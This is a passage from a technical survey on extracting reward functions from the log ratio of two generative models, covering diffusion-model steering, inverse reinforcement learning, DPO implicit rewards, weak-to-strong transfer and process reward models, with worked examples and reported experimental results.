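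$$\rho(x,t)=\log\frac{p_t^{\text{good}}(x)}{p_t^{\text{base}}(x)}=\log\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\big[e^{G(x_0)}\,\big|\,x_t=x\big]-\log Z.$$

With no noise, this is the return up to a constant. With noise, it is a soft average of the returns of all the clean trips the noisy one might turn into. In *Reward Score Matching*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) use the same relation in the other direction. They start from a known reward and describe tuning a diffusion model as adding the gradient of this average to the model's score. They call the average a value function, which plays the same role as the value of a state at a fork in the road.

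Noise can shrink differences in relative reward. For example, if the base model produces two clean trips equally often, one at position −1 with return 0 and one at +1 with return 1, their relative rewards differ by 1 without noise. With $\sigma_t=1$, the difference between the points −1 and +1 falls to 0.74, because a noisy trip seen at +1 may have started at −1. With $\sigma_t=3$, it falls to 0.10. Recovering the reward itself therefore requires evaluating $\rho$ at or near zero noise, even though steering uses $\rho$ at every noise level.

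The exponential is also an assumption about how the good model was produced. *Elucidating the Design Space of Regression-based Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses DiffusionNFT, which treats the reward itself as the probability that an output is optimal, and shows that the improved distribution is then the old one multiplied by the reward, not by its exponential. The log ratio between the two distributions would be the logarithm of the reward. It would rank outputs correctly, but rewards of 0.1 and 0.2 would come out as far apart as 0.4 and 0.8.

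### Only one correction turns one model into the other

Nuti and colleagues first ask whether a suitable steering term exists at all. Take two sampling processes with the same noise $g$ and the same starting distribution, one with drift $f^{(1)}$ and the other with drift $f^{(2)}$, where the drift is everything in the equation that multiplies $dt$. Add an unknown correction $h$ to the first drift. Their theorem states that exactly one choice of $h$ makes the corrected process coincide with the second at every moment:

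$$h(x,t)=f^{(2)}(x,t)-f^{(1)}(x,t).$$

The drifts and the correction must be Lipschitz, meaning that each changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input. Two diffusion samplers with the same schedule differ only in their scores, so applying the theorem means adding $s_{\text{good}}-s_{\text{base}}$ to the base score.

This choice works because it makes the two equations identical. It is also the only choice that works. The two processes share the same noise, which cancels when one is subtracted from the other, leaving only the accumulated difference between $h$ and $f^{(2)}-f^{(1)}$ along the path. If the processes coincide, this accumulated difference is zero at every moment, so $h$ must equal $f^{(2)}-f^{(1)}$ everywhere on the path. Random noise can carry the path arbitrarily close to any point, so by continuity the two functions are equal at every point.

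This uniqueness depends on requiring the denoising process to match at every step. If only the finished trips need to have the right distribution, other scores can work too. *On gauge freedom, conservativity and intrinsic dimensionality estimation in diffusion models* (2024) constructs a model of a bell-shaped distribution whose score is wrong by a rotating component, yet whose samples follow the distribution exactly. The rotation moves probability around the centre without changing the density anywhere. So two diffusion models can both produce excellent samples even though the difference between their scores is not the gradient of any reward.

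### When the difference is not a slope

A field of arrows is conservative if it is the gradient of some function. Adding up the arrows along any path between two points then gives the change in that function. True scores are gradients of log densities, so they are conservative, and so is the difference between two of them. With perfect models, the relative reward at a point is the sum of the score differences along any path from a fixed reference point, and it is unique up to a constant at each noise level.

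Arrows can also circle the origin, with the arrow $(-y,x)$ at the point $(x,y)$. On the circle of radius 1 around the origin, every arrow has length 1 and points along the circle, so a full lap adds up to $2\pi\approx 6.28$. The starting point would have to be worth 6.28 more than itself, which is impossible. In *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that such a field implies cyclic preferences that no reward function can represent, with a first action better than a second, the second better than a third and the third better than the first.

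Ordinary training does not force a network's score to be conservative. Aarts, Habibi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Generative diffusion models for lattice field theory* that the training error splits into an error in the gradient part and the size of the rotating part. Training shrinks the rotating part towards zero, but finite training does not remove it. They found a small rotation in models of a two-dimensional distribution from physics. Thornton and colleagues found that a well-trained image model was approximately conservative except close to zero noise, and *Diffusion Models for Sampling Near Criticality in Lattice Field Theories* (2026) also measured the largest rotation at the smallest diffusion time. This is unfortunate because zero noise is where $\rho$ equals the return.

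Nuti and colleagues respond by settling for the closest field that is a gradient. At each noise level they look for

$$h_t=\arg\min_{v}\int\big\|v(x)-\big(s_{\text{good}}(x,t)-s_{\text{base}}(x,t)\big)\big\|^2dx,$$

where $v$ ranges over gradient fields and their limits. They prove that there is exactly one minimiser, and that the gradient of a smooth function can come as close to it as one likes. Geometrically, this is a projection, like dropping a perpendicular from a point to a plane. Suppose the score difference is $(1,0)+0.1\,(-y,x)$, a steady push to the right plus a slight rotation. If one measures the error on samples spread evenly around the origin, the closest gradient field is $(1,0)$. The recovered reward is then $x$, and the rotation disappears.

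Their proposition weights errors equally over all of space, so it requires the squared score difference to have a finite integral. Even two bell curves of equal width with different centres violate this condition, because their scores differ by the same amount everywhere. The training loss avoids the problem by averaging over noisy data, but the projection then depends on which data one uses.

An alternative is to avoid the problem by building diffusion models that output a single number, the energy, which is minus the log density up to a constant. The program differentiates the energy to get the score. With two of these models, the relative reward is the base energy minus the good energy, with no further training. Aarts and colleagues note that training takes more computation because it has to differentiate the network twice. *Give Me a Brake!* (2026) summarises a long debate on whether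 requiring the score to be a gradient harms ordinary diffusion models. In principle it should do no harm, because the correct score at each noise level is a gradient anyway, and one comparison found equal performance when the architectures were similar. Thornton and colleagues convert an existing model into an energy with the same kind of projection that Nuti and colleagues apply to the difference between two models.

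### Training the reward network

The reward is a network $\rho_\theta(x,t)$ with a single output. Nuti and colleagues train it by gradient alignment, which means making its gradient match the score difference:

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{t,\,x_t}\Big[\big\|\nabla_x\rho_\theta(x_t,t)-\big(s_{\text{good}}(x_t,t)-s_{\text{base}}(x_t,t)\big)\big\|^2\Big].$$

The main algorithm repeatedly draws a batch of clean trajectories from a dataset, adds a random level of noise to each, and adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the loss. The two diffusion models stay frozen, and no step uses a simulator or trains a policy. Each update must differentiate the reward network first with respect to its input and then with respect to its parameters, but the network is small. In the maze experiments, the diffusion models took about 24 hours each to train on one graphics card, and the reward networks took about two hours.

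A second version needs no dataset because the two models generate the training examples. At each step, both models denoise the same noisy input by one step, the program records both results, and generation continues from one of them. Half of the runs continue from the base model's result and half from the good model's, so the training inputs are typical of both. The reward network then learns to match its gradient to the difference between the two recorded results. Nuti and colleagues found that aligning the gradient with differences between denoised outputs worked slightly better than aligning it with score differences. The two kinds of difference are similar up to a factor that depends on the noise level.

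The method so far assigns a number to a whole trajectory. To get a reward for each step, they restrict the network to an average over the $N$ steps of the trajectory,

$$\rho_\theta(\tau,t)=\frac{g_\theta(s_1,a_1,t)+\dots+g_\theta(s_N,a_N,t)}{N},$$

with one small network $g_\theta$ scoring each noisy state and action in turn. Then $g_\theta(s,a,0)$ serves as the reward of a single clean step, although these numbers may be advantages instead of immediate rewards.

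### Finding the goal in a maze

The cleanest test uses Maze2D, a simulation in which an agent accelerates a ball through a maze. For each of four mazes, Nuti and colleagues trained a base model on trips between random starting points and random goals. They also trained eight good models per maze, 32 in all, each on trips to one fixed goal. Because the base trips go everywhere, they approximate the neutral behaviour for which the log ratio is the good agent's own return. For each good model, they trained five reward networks with different random seeds.

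They averaged the learned reward over all the base trips passing through each cell, then checked which cell had the highest average. In 125 of 160 cases (78.12%), that cell was within one cell of the true goal. The success rate was almost the same in complicated mazes (77.50%) as in simple ones (78.75%). One cell is a generous margin in the smallest maze, which has only a handful of open cells. The reported uncertainty of 6.40 percentage points was calculated as if the 160 runs were independent, but groups of five share the same two diffusion models, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

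A second check was whether the reward could distinguish good trips from base trips. A simple classifier given only the predicted reward was right 83.76% of the time on average, ranging from 65.33% to 97.26% across the good models. Perfect accuracy isn't possible because some base trips happen to head for the same goal.

Nuti and colleagues also ran a more telling test, in which they discarded the diffusion models and trained new agents from scratch on the learned reward. Averaged over the four mazes, these agents earned 73.72% as much true reward as agents trained on the true reward itself, while an agent acting at random earns almost nothing. The figure was about 80% in the two simple mazes and between 65% and 69% in the two larger ones. Agents can only do this if the learned reward can guide them without a base model that already behaves sensibly. Since the agents trained in the same mazes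 the data came from, the test does not distinguish a true reward from an advantage.

The method also worked fairly well with little data. The main experiments used 10 million recorded steps per dataset, but with only 10,000 steps, or tens of trips, the peak was at the goal in 75.0% of 24 test configurations.

### Steering weak walkers

The base agents in the mazes were competent but had no particular goal, while those in the next experiments were bad at the task. HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d are simulated two-dimensional robots that should move forward as fast as possible. Nuti and colleagues trained base models on recordings with low rewards and good models on an expert's recordings, extracted a reward, and used it to steer the base models. For comparison, they steered with a classifier of the same architecture, trained to tell base recordings from expert ones. They also steered medium-quality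 models that had not been used to train the reward.

| Model steered | Robot | Unsteered | Classifier | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original base | HalfCheetah | 30.38 | 30.41 | 31.65 |
| Original base | Hopper | 24.67 | 25.12 | 27.04 |
| Original base | Walker2d | 28.20 | 27.98 | 38.40 |
| Original base | Mean | 27.75 | 27.84 | 32.36 |
| Unseen medium | HalfCheetah | 59.41 | 70.79 | 69.32 |
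| Unseen medium | Hopper | 58.80 | 59.42 | 64.97 |
| Unseen medium | Walker2d | 96.12 | 96.75 | 102.05 |
| Unseen medium | Mean | 71.44 | 75.65 | 78.78 |

Steering with the learned reward improved scores in all six cases, but among the original base models the only large gain was on Walker2d. According to the theorem, perfect steering would turn the base model into the good one. If these are the benchmark's usual scores, where 100 is expert level, steering on Walker2d covered about a seventh of the distance from the base model's score to an expert's. Results also depended on the guidance scale and on how early in denoising the steering stopped. With poorly chosen settings, Hopper's score fell to 19.65, below the unsteered models' score.

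The log-odds of an ideal classifier equal the log ratio, so it is surprising that the classifier did so badly on the original base models. This is probably because low-quality and expert recordings hardly overlap. A classifier can then give every trajectory a probability near 0 or 1 without having learned how its output should change as a trajectory gradually improves. Steering uses only this slope, which gradient alignment trains directly. On the medium HalfCheetah model, the classifier did slightly better than gradient alignment, but the difference was smaller than the reported uncertainty.

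Nuti and colleagues also trained new low-quality models with different random seeds, and the rewards learned earlier raised these models' mean score from 28.38 to 33.50. This success with unseen models is better evidence of a learned reward than the size of the gains, because a correction that worked only on the model it came from might just patch that model's errors. However, the robots' bodies and task stayed the same.

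### Safer images

The last experiment uses Stable Diffusion, an image generator with 859 million parameters, instead of a sequential decision task. Safe Stable Diffusion has the same weights but changes the sampling procedure to also push each image away from a set of undesirable prompts. Nuti and colleagues treated the ordinary sampler as the base model and the safer one as the good model. They used the version of the algorithm that needs no dataset, and generated training data from 4,703 prompts designed to make Stable Diffusion produce inappropriate images.

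The learned reward separated the two samplers' outputs with over 90% accuracy, but this figure doesn't measure how well it detects harm. The safer sampler's images might also differ in other ways, such as style, and a few are presumably harmful but would still count as good. The evidence about harm comes from visual inspection. Within batches of images, the ones with the highest reward were safe, and the ones with the lowest typically contained disturbing or hateful material. A stronger test would be to have people label images from a single sampler for harm and compare their labels with the reward.

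In this case the difference between the two samplers was also known beforehand. They have identical weights and differ only in the push away from undesirable prompts, and the reward network learned to output a number whose slope approximates that push. Nuti and colleagues suggest, but did not test, using the method to audit large models trained on different datasets, where the difference is unknown.

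### Using the difference without fitting a reward

Later work has mostly used the difference between two diffusion models without extracting a reward from it. *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself* (2024) steers an image model with a worse version of the same model. At each step, it adds the difference between the good and bad models' outputs, multiplied by a weight $w$, to the bad model's output and uses the result. With $w=1$ this reproduces the good model, and a larger $w$ moves the output beyond the good model's, away from the bad model's.

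In one test, the researchers damaged a trained model slightly to get the good version and more heavily to get the bad one. They measured quality by FID, a distance between generated and real images, where lower is better. The bad version scored 9.73. Steering the slightly damaged model with $w=2$ gave a score of 2.56, which matches the undamaged original. Going beyond the good model works in this test because both models approximate the same set of images and have the same kind of error to different degrees. The researchers stress that the two models must have this kind of error in common. The method improves samples but doesn't produce a score that could be used to judge an image or train another agent.

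Doubling a score difference also only approximates doubling the reward. In the example with trips at −1 and +1 and $\sigma_t=1$, the relative rewards differ by 0.74, so doubling the difference gives 1.47. If the return itself doubled, the correct difference at that noise level would be 1.33. Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, derive the missing term for a related problem. They start from several models tuned on different rewards, including 13 versions of Stable Diffusion, and treat each one's log ratio to the shared original as its reward. To predict the model that tuning on a weighted sum of these rewards would produce, they combine the models' denoised guesses with the same weights. They leave out the missing term because it is hard to compute.

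*Diffusing States and Matching Scores* (2024) applies score comparison to imitation. It compares an expert's noisy states with a learner's and trains the learner until the two match. As in GAIL, the learner needs an environment to act in during training.

### What one good model reveals on its own

A base model takes data and computing time, so it is worth asking how far the good model gets alone. Suppose a diffusion model generates single actions $a$ given a state $s$, and the expert it imitates follows the maximum-entropy rule, choosing actions with probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}$. Then $\log\pi(a|s)=Q(s,a)/\alpha-\log Z(s)$. The last term doesn't depend on the action, and differentiating removes it:

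$$\nabla_a Q(s,a)=\alpha\,\nabla_a\log\pi(a|s).$$

The score of one good model is thus the slope of $Q$, the value of an action including everything that follows. Ji and colleagues' method, EnergyFlow, represents the policy as an energy function, which makes the learned field conservative and allows $Q$ to be recovered up to a scale. The unknown term now differs for every state, so EnergyFlow can rank two ways of steering on the same bend but cannot compare an action on the bend with one on the motorway.

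EnergyFlow imitates well, succeeding in 93.8% of attempts on average across five simulated manipulation tasks, compared with 91.2% for an ordinary diffusion policy. To test the reward, Ji and colleagues trained new agents on two of the tasks. Agents that used the raw energy as a reward stopped improving early. The researchers then subtracted the average energy of 16 random actions in each state. This cancels the unknown term and leaves the value of the chosen action minus the average value of a random one. Agents trained on this difference succeeded almost as often as agents trained on a detailed hand-written reward. Evaluating the energy near zero noise was important, as expected from the formula for $\rho$. Success on one task fell from 95.3% at diffusion time 0.001 to 72.6% at 0.5.

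The centred reward still isn't the expert's reward, because it is high wherever a good action is much better than a random one, as it is at every moment on a narrow mountain road. A car trained to maximise this reward over a whole trip could learn to take the mountain road instead of the motorway. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that a term that depends only on the state can change the best policy in tasks with many steps.

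Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, go on from $Q$ to a reward in three stages. The first trains a network for $Q$ so that its slope matches the diffusion policy's score, with an extra rule that expert actions must score higher than slightly altered ones. It also computes the value $V$ of each state from $Q$. The second stage estimates the missing term $b(s)$. The third subtracts the discounted value of the next state, which leaves the immediate reward:

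$$r(s,a)=Q(s,a)+b(s)-\gamma\big(V(s')+b(s')\big).$$

Demonstrations alone cannot determine $b$, since any value function is consistent with some reward. Chen and colleagues choose the $b$ that keeps the implied rewards small, and require the value to be zero in states where the task is over. In the earlier fork example, the slip road gives 0 and leads to a motorway worth 2, while the town street gives 1 and ends the trip. We can infer only that the slip road is better by 1 in total from the expert's choices. If the three actions are weighted equally, the smallest rewards consistent with this are 1/3 for the slip road, 1/3 for the motorway and −1/3 for the street. An agent trained on these rewards would choose the right route, but if the motorway closed, it would still take the slip road even though the street would then be better.

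The assumption worked well on six simulated tasks. The recovered rewards had an average correlation of 0.77 with the true ones, and 0.85 when only the ranking counted. The best averages among eight other methods were 0.69 and 0.76. Leaving out $b$ made the results worse in every task. The method was also fast, because it never alternates between improving a reward and retraining a policy. On the smallest maze it took 0.43 hours, including training the diffusion policy, while the fastest other method took 1.38 hours. Performance declined with half or a quarter of the demonstrations.

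### What the second model adds

Chen and colleagues' method also uses a second distribution, although they describe it as different from extracting rewards from several diffusion models. Their formula subtracts the score of a simple reference policy, such as uniformly random actions, and they also need recordings of that policy. A method with one trained model in effect compares that model with a base the researcher has chosen by hand.

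A trained base model learns ordinary behaviour from data instead of relying on this guess, which matters most when that behaviour is far from uniform. For example, cars stay on the road in both careful and aimless driving. A reward based on one model's density would favour staying on the road, but this shared habit cancels out in the difference between the two models.

Nuti and colleagues avoid a separate unknown term for every state because their models cover whole trajectories, including the states. Subtracting two models that only generate actions would leave those terms in place, as in EnergyFlow, so different states would still not be comparable. A second model also cannot locate the reward at the fork, since neither driver has any choice to make once on the motorway. All three methods still assume that the good model imitates an expert who is optimal, or who errs only in the way the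 maximum-entropy model allows.

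## What reward lies in the difference between two language models?

A language model outputs a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. The log ratio of two language models is therefore simple to compute by running both on the same answer and subtracting one log probability from the other. It is harder to obtain a good model whose difference from the base model is meaningful. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the good model so that this difference explains which answers people preferred.

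### The term that cancels

DPO shortens an older procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that procedure, people choose between two answers to the same prompt, and engineers use the Bradley-Terry formula to fit a reward model $r(x,y)$, for prompt $x$ and answer $y$, to these choices. They then train the language model $\pi$ to get a high average reward, with a penalty for moving far from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is the language model before this training and serves as the base model. The log-ratio identity comes from this same objective, with the temperature now called $\beta$. The penalty keeps the language model's answers close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate.

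By the identity, the best model satisfies

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

Computing $Z(x)$ would require a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, and two answers to the same prompt share the same $Z(x)$, so it cancels. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, put what remains straight into the formula and train the language model $\pi_\theta$ on people's choices by minimising

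$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\Big),$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ the rejected one, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. The separate reward model disappears. In its place is the implicit reward, $\beta$ times the log ratio of the trained model to the reference model.

Each training step raises the log probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The size of the step depends on how wrongly the implicit reward ranks the pair, so pairs already in the right order by a wide margin have little effect. In Rafailov and colleagues' tests, the language model degenerated without this weighting. Models trained with it, which had up to 6 billion parameters, did at least as well as models trained by reinforcement learning at controlling sentiment, summarising and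 dialogue.

DPO doesn't need a near-optimal demonstrator. Both answers in a pair normally come from the reference model, and both may be poor, as long as someone can tell which is better. Rafailov and colleagues also proved that the log-ratio form excludes nothing that could be learned from comparisons. Any reward in the Bradley-Terry model takes this form once we subtract $\beta\log Z(x)$ from it. Because this term depends on the prompt $x$, the resulting reward cannot be used to compare answers to different prompts.

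### Splitting an answer into tokens

Suppose someone asks whether to overtake on a bend, and a model can answer "Yes carefully", "Yes quickly", "No wait" or "No never". Before preference training, it starts with "Yes" 80% of the time and chooses evenly between the second words. After training, it starts with "No" 60% of the time, and it chooses "carefully" after "Yes" and "wait" after "No" 75% of the time. With $\beta=1$, the scores are as follows.

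| Answer | Probability before | Probability after | First token's score | Second token's score | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No, wait | 0.10 | 0.45 | 1.10 | 0.41 | 1.50 |
| No, never | 0.10 | 0.15 | 1.10 | −0.69 | 0.41 |
| Yes, carefully | 0.40 | 0.30 | −0.69 | 0.41 | −0.29 |
| Yes, quickly | 0.40 | 0.10 | −0.69 | −0.69 | −1.39 |

A token's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability after training to its probability before. "No" went from 0.2 to 0.6, so its score is $\log 3\approx 1.10$. An answer's token scores add up to its implicit reward, apart from rounding, because the answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, these rewards imply that a judge would choose "No, wait" over "Yes, quickly" about 95% of the time.

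This method suits text because adding a token has only one possible outcome. Chance therefore adds nothing to the sum, and the token scores are advantages. The score of 1.10 for "No" depends on what comes next, as the slip road's score does.

### Transferring a small model's reward to a larger one

Preference training is cheaper for a small model than for a large one. Zhu and colleagues therefore train only a small model on preferences, and then use its implicit reward to train the large one. Their method, Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization, runs the small model's two versions on answers from a dataset and adjusts the large model to minimise

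$$\frac{1}{|y|}\Big(\gamma\log\frac{\pi_\theta^{\text{large}}(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\text{large}}(y|x)}-\log\frac{\pi^{\text{small}}(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\text{small}}(y|x)}\Big)^2,$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer. The answers need not come in pairs, and even a set of rejected answers works, because the small model supplies the judgement.

With $\gamma=1$, the large model is trained to copy the small model's changes. If "No, wait" became 4.5 times as likely in the small model, it should become 4.5 times as likely in the large one. With $\gamma=0.5$, the factor is $4.5^2\approx 20$, which amounts to doubling the reward. Sometimes the target is impossible to reach. For example, a large model that already gives "No, wait" a probability of 0.3 cannot make it 4.5 times as likely, since the probability would exceed 1. The loss leaves out the normalising constant that would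 correct for this, so training can only approach the target.

Zhu and colleagues first tested the method with a reward they had written, which was 0 for summaries of 20 to 30 tokens and −1 for all others. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on this reward and transferred the difference to one with 7 billion. The large model's summaries fell in the target range about as often as those of a model trained directly on the reward, and their lengths were distributed differently from those of the small model's summaries. The transfer had apparently conveyed the goal and not just the small model's distribution of lengths.

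They then used real preference data and measured the win rate on Arena-Hard, where a judge model compares answers with a fixed opponent's.

| Starting models | Small model, before → after DPO | Large model at the start | Large model after DPO | Large model after transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Base | 0.9 → 2.6 | 5.3 | 10.7 | 29.0 |
| Qwen2-Instruct | 2.4 → 4.0 | 39.7 | 39.3 | 49.6 |

Zhu and colleagues call this amplification but don't explain it. For the instruction-tuned models, it may be partly an artefact of the scale, since a gain of 1.6 points is harder to achieve near zero than near 40. Measured by the odds of winning, the large model gained less than the small one (49% against 69%). The effect remains for the base models, where the odds rose about threefold in the small model and sevenfold in the large one. The choice of $\gamma$ probably contributes too, because values below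 1 scale up the small model's reward by design. Such values gave the best results in a dialogue test, where Zhu and colleagues used $\gamma=0.1$.

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) reports much worse results for this method. Transfer from newer 3-billion-parameter models lowered the average score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 35.2 to 25.6, and that of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from 26.5 to 18.1. These runs come from a paper that proposes a competing method, and the outcome may depend on settings such as $\gamma$, but they make it doubtful that one can copy log ratios between models without careful tuning.

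The competing method, ConG, uses the small model's reward to write training examples. It generates each answer token by token, choosing token $a$ after text $s$ with probability proportional to

$$\frac{\pi^{\text{small}}(a|s)}{\pi^{\text{small}}_{\text{ref}}(a|s)^{\,1-\alpha}},$$

where $\alpha$ is now a setting between 0 and 1. At $\alpha=1$ this is ordinary sampling from the trained small model, and lower values give more weight to the log ratio. In the overtaking example, the probability of starting with "No" is 60% at $\alpha=1$, 75% at $\alpha=0.5$ and 86% at $\alpha=0$.

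Sampling by the ratio alone can produce nonsense. A bizarre token whose probability rose from one in a million to one in ten thousand has a ratio of 100, far above the ratio of 3 for "No". ConG therefore excludes any token whose probability in the trained small model is below a set fraction of the most likely token's. The large model first learns to imitate the resulting answers. It then writes its own answers, and DPO trains it to prefer the small models' contrastive answers to its own.

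ConG raised the average scores of the two large models to 52.7 and 41.6. Values of $\alpha$ between 0.3 and 0.5 worked best, so the most useful signal was a mixture of the log ratio and the trained model's own probabilities. Gains were larger when the small model was closer in size to the large one. Zhu and colleagues had more success with a wide gap in size. Their model with 0.5 billion parameters raised their 7-billion-parameter model to 45.0 on Arena-Hard, even though DPO had not improved the small model's own performance.

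### Scoring the steps of a solution

A solution to a maths problem may have ten steps, and a reward for the final answer does not show which step went wrong. A process reward model scores each step. According to *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), training one usually requires solutions labelled with the position of their first wrong step. Math-Shepherd avoids human labelling by having a model complete the solution several times from each step and labelling the step by how many completions reach the right answer. With eight completions per step, a ten-step solution needs 80 extra completions.

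Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, score each step of a solution using only labels on final answers. They train a model so that its implicit reward, $\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$, separates correct from incorrect solutions, then score each step by how much it adds to that reward. In one version, they treat the sigmoid of the implicit reward as the probability that a solution is correct and train with cross-entropy loss, which makes the implicit reward the log-odds of correctness. This version doesn't need correct and incorrect solutions to come in pairs.

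They proved that the score of an unfinished answer has a definite meaning. If $y_{\le t}$ is the answer up to step $t$, the sum of its scores is

$$\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{\hat r(y)/\beta}\,\big|\,y_{\le t}\big],$$

where $\hat r$ is the implicit reward of a complete answer and the average runs over the ways the reference model might finish. In the example, "No" can lead to a reward of 1.50 or 0.41, with equal probability under the reference model. The exponential average is 1.10, which is indeed the score of "No". It lies between the plain average, 0.95, and the maximum, 1.50. Math-Shepherd labels correspond to these two extremes, and Yuan and colleagues argue that the plain average tends to be too low, because a weak model fails to finish even promising solutions, while the maximum is too high.

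This argument supports the form of the score but doesn't show that the score is accurate. The formula holds for any two language models, even if one is badly trained and the implicit reward favours wrong solutions. Only experiments can show whether the step scores are useful.

Yuan and colleagues used 33,000 maths problems with eight solutions each, written by a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters, and labelled every solution by its final answer. To test the scores, they had three models write 4, 16 or 64 solutions to each test problem, scored each solution by its worst step, and picked the one with the highest score. A single attempt by these models is right 39.1% of the time on average. Picking by the DPO version's scores raised this to 50.4%, and the classification version reached 48.4%. Their own implementation of Math-Shepherd reached 47.8% and required 38.8 times as much computation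 as the classification version. Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels to the implicit method brought no improvement. Choosing the most common final answer did better than the classification version alone, and combining the two did better still.

Two of the trained models were surprisingly bad at solving problems themselves. The base model solved 45.2% of a set of test problems, while the DPO version solved 25.8% and the classification version 28.6%. A third version, trained with an objective called KTO, solved 46.6% but was the worst judge. The "good model" can therefore be worse than the base model at solving problems even when their log ratio is a useful reward. This is possible because the training objective fits ratios. If training halves the probability of correct solutions, makes wrong solutions a hundred times less likely and shifts the remaining probability to gibberish, the log ratio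 still ranks every correct solution above every wrong one.

### What one model's probabilities contain

In the same tests, Yuan and colleagues scored steps using the original Llama model's log probabilities, without a comparison model or further training. Accuracy was 45.8%, well above the 39.1% for a single attempt. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalist Reward Models* that this can work because any language model trained to predict the next token already contains a reward, which they call endogenous.

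Their derivation starts with a form of inverse reinforcement learning that looks for the function $Q(s,a)$ that best explains the demonstrations. Here $s$ is the text so far and $a$ the next token. Under the maximum-entropy rule with temperature $\alpha$, the best $Q$ is the one whose probabilities, proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}$, make the recorded tokens most likely. Ordinary training of a language model solves the same problem. The model computes a number called a logit for each possible token, turns the logits into probabilities with the same exponential formula, and adjusts them to make the recorded text likely. So the logits are a solution for $Q$. Subtracting the value of the next state gives a reward for each token:

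$$\hat r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s')=\alpha\log\pi(a|s)+V(s)-V(s'),\qquad V(s)=\alpha\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}.$$

When the token rewards are summed over a whole answer, the intermediate values cancel, leaving $\alpha\log\pi(y|x)+V(x)$. The last term depends only on the prompt, so ranking two answers to the same prompt by this reward means ranking them by probability. The individual token rewards are less certain because the probabilities leave the value function ambiguous. For example, adding 5 to every logit in one state changes no probability, but it raises the reward of the token chosen there by 5 and lowers that of the token before it by 5.

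On RM-Bench, a test of choosing the better of two answers, an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters scored 70.2% by this method. The best of four purpose-built reward models scored 70.1%, and the best other way of using the same Qwen model as a judge scored 64.6%. Accuracy with this method varied widely by subject, from 91.2% on safety and 84.7% on chat to 56.7% on maths and 53.2% on code, where guessing would give 50%. Because the model was trained further on instructions after learning to predict the next word, the result does not isolate what pretraining provides. The prompt also affects the reward. With instructions suited to academic writing, accuracy was 76.9% on academic preferences and 52.6% on entertainment.

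Li and colleagues then used a maths model's endogenous reward to train the same model further, and its average score on five benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8. In their example, the original model drifts into nonsense and Python code, while the retrained model gives a short, clear solution. Part of the gain may come from the model producing its unlikely outputs less often. A second round of training would bring no further gain, because the retrained model is already optimal for the reward that would be extracted from it.

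The theory also bounds how far each model falls short of the expert. If $H$ is the length of an answer and $\varepsilon$ the largest error in any token's log probability, the shortfall is at most about $H^2\varepsilon$ for the original model and $H\varepsilon$ for the retrained one. A smaller upper bound does not guarantee a smaller shortfall. More importantly, both bounds assume that whoever wrote the training text followed the maximum-entropy rule under the true reward. The method needs no labels, but it relies on an expert demonstrator more than DPO does, and for a pretrained model that expert is the people who wrote the web.

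If the reward is based on one model's probability, it includes everything that makes text common. In the overtaking example, the trained model alone gives "Yes, carefully" a probability of 0.30 and "No, never" 0.15. The log ratio ranks "No, never" higher, which was the aim of the preference training. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A language model should know about it, but should not repeat it in half of its answers on the subject. A reward based on one model's probability would score the misconception as highly as the truth. Length also matters, because each extra token lowers an answer's log probability but can raise or lower a log ratio. Li and colleagues assume equal lengths in their theory and warn that training on a model's own reward could amplify its biases.

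Dividing by a base model does not always help. Yuan and colleagues could score steps without the reference model after DPO training and lose no accuracy. Their reference model had already had preference training and gave good steps high probability, so dividing by it lowered the scores of those steps. A log ratio contains only the difference between two models' goals, so it leaves out the part of the goal that this reference model already shared.

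### Why new wording can reverse the reward

The usual alternative to an implicit reward is a scoring head. A language model converts the prompt and answer into a list of numbers, called a hidden representation, and the head computes the reward as a weighted sum of these numbers. Earlier studies had found that implicit rewards tend to generalise worse than rewards from a scoring head. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares the two using the same language models, preference data and loss.

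One suggested explanation was that an implicit reward model has to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. Razin and colleagues tested this with the puzzle of finding a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start, where solutions are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit reward distinguished correct from incorrect routes 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the scoring head, but the language model behind it could not produce any correct routes. They also proved that an implicit reward model can learn to distinguish correct from incorrect answers perfectly without becoming much more likely to write correct ones. If correct answers must score at least $\delta$ above incorrect ones, their total probability need not grow by more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta=\beta$, a model that starts with a one in a billion chance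 of writing a correct answer can still have a chance below three in a billion after training.

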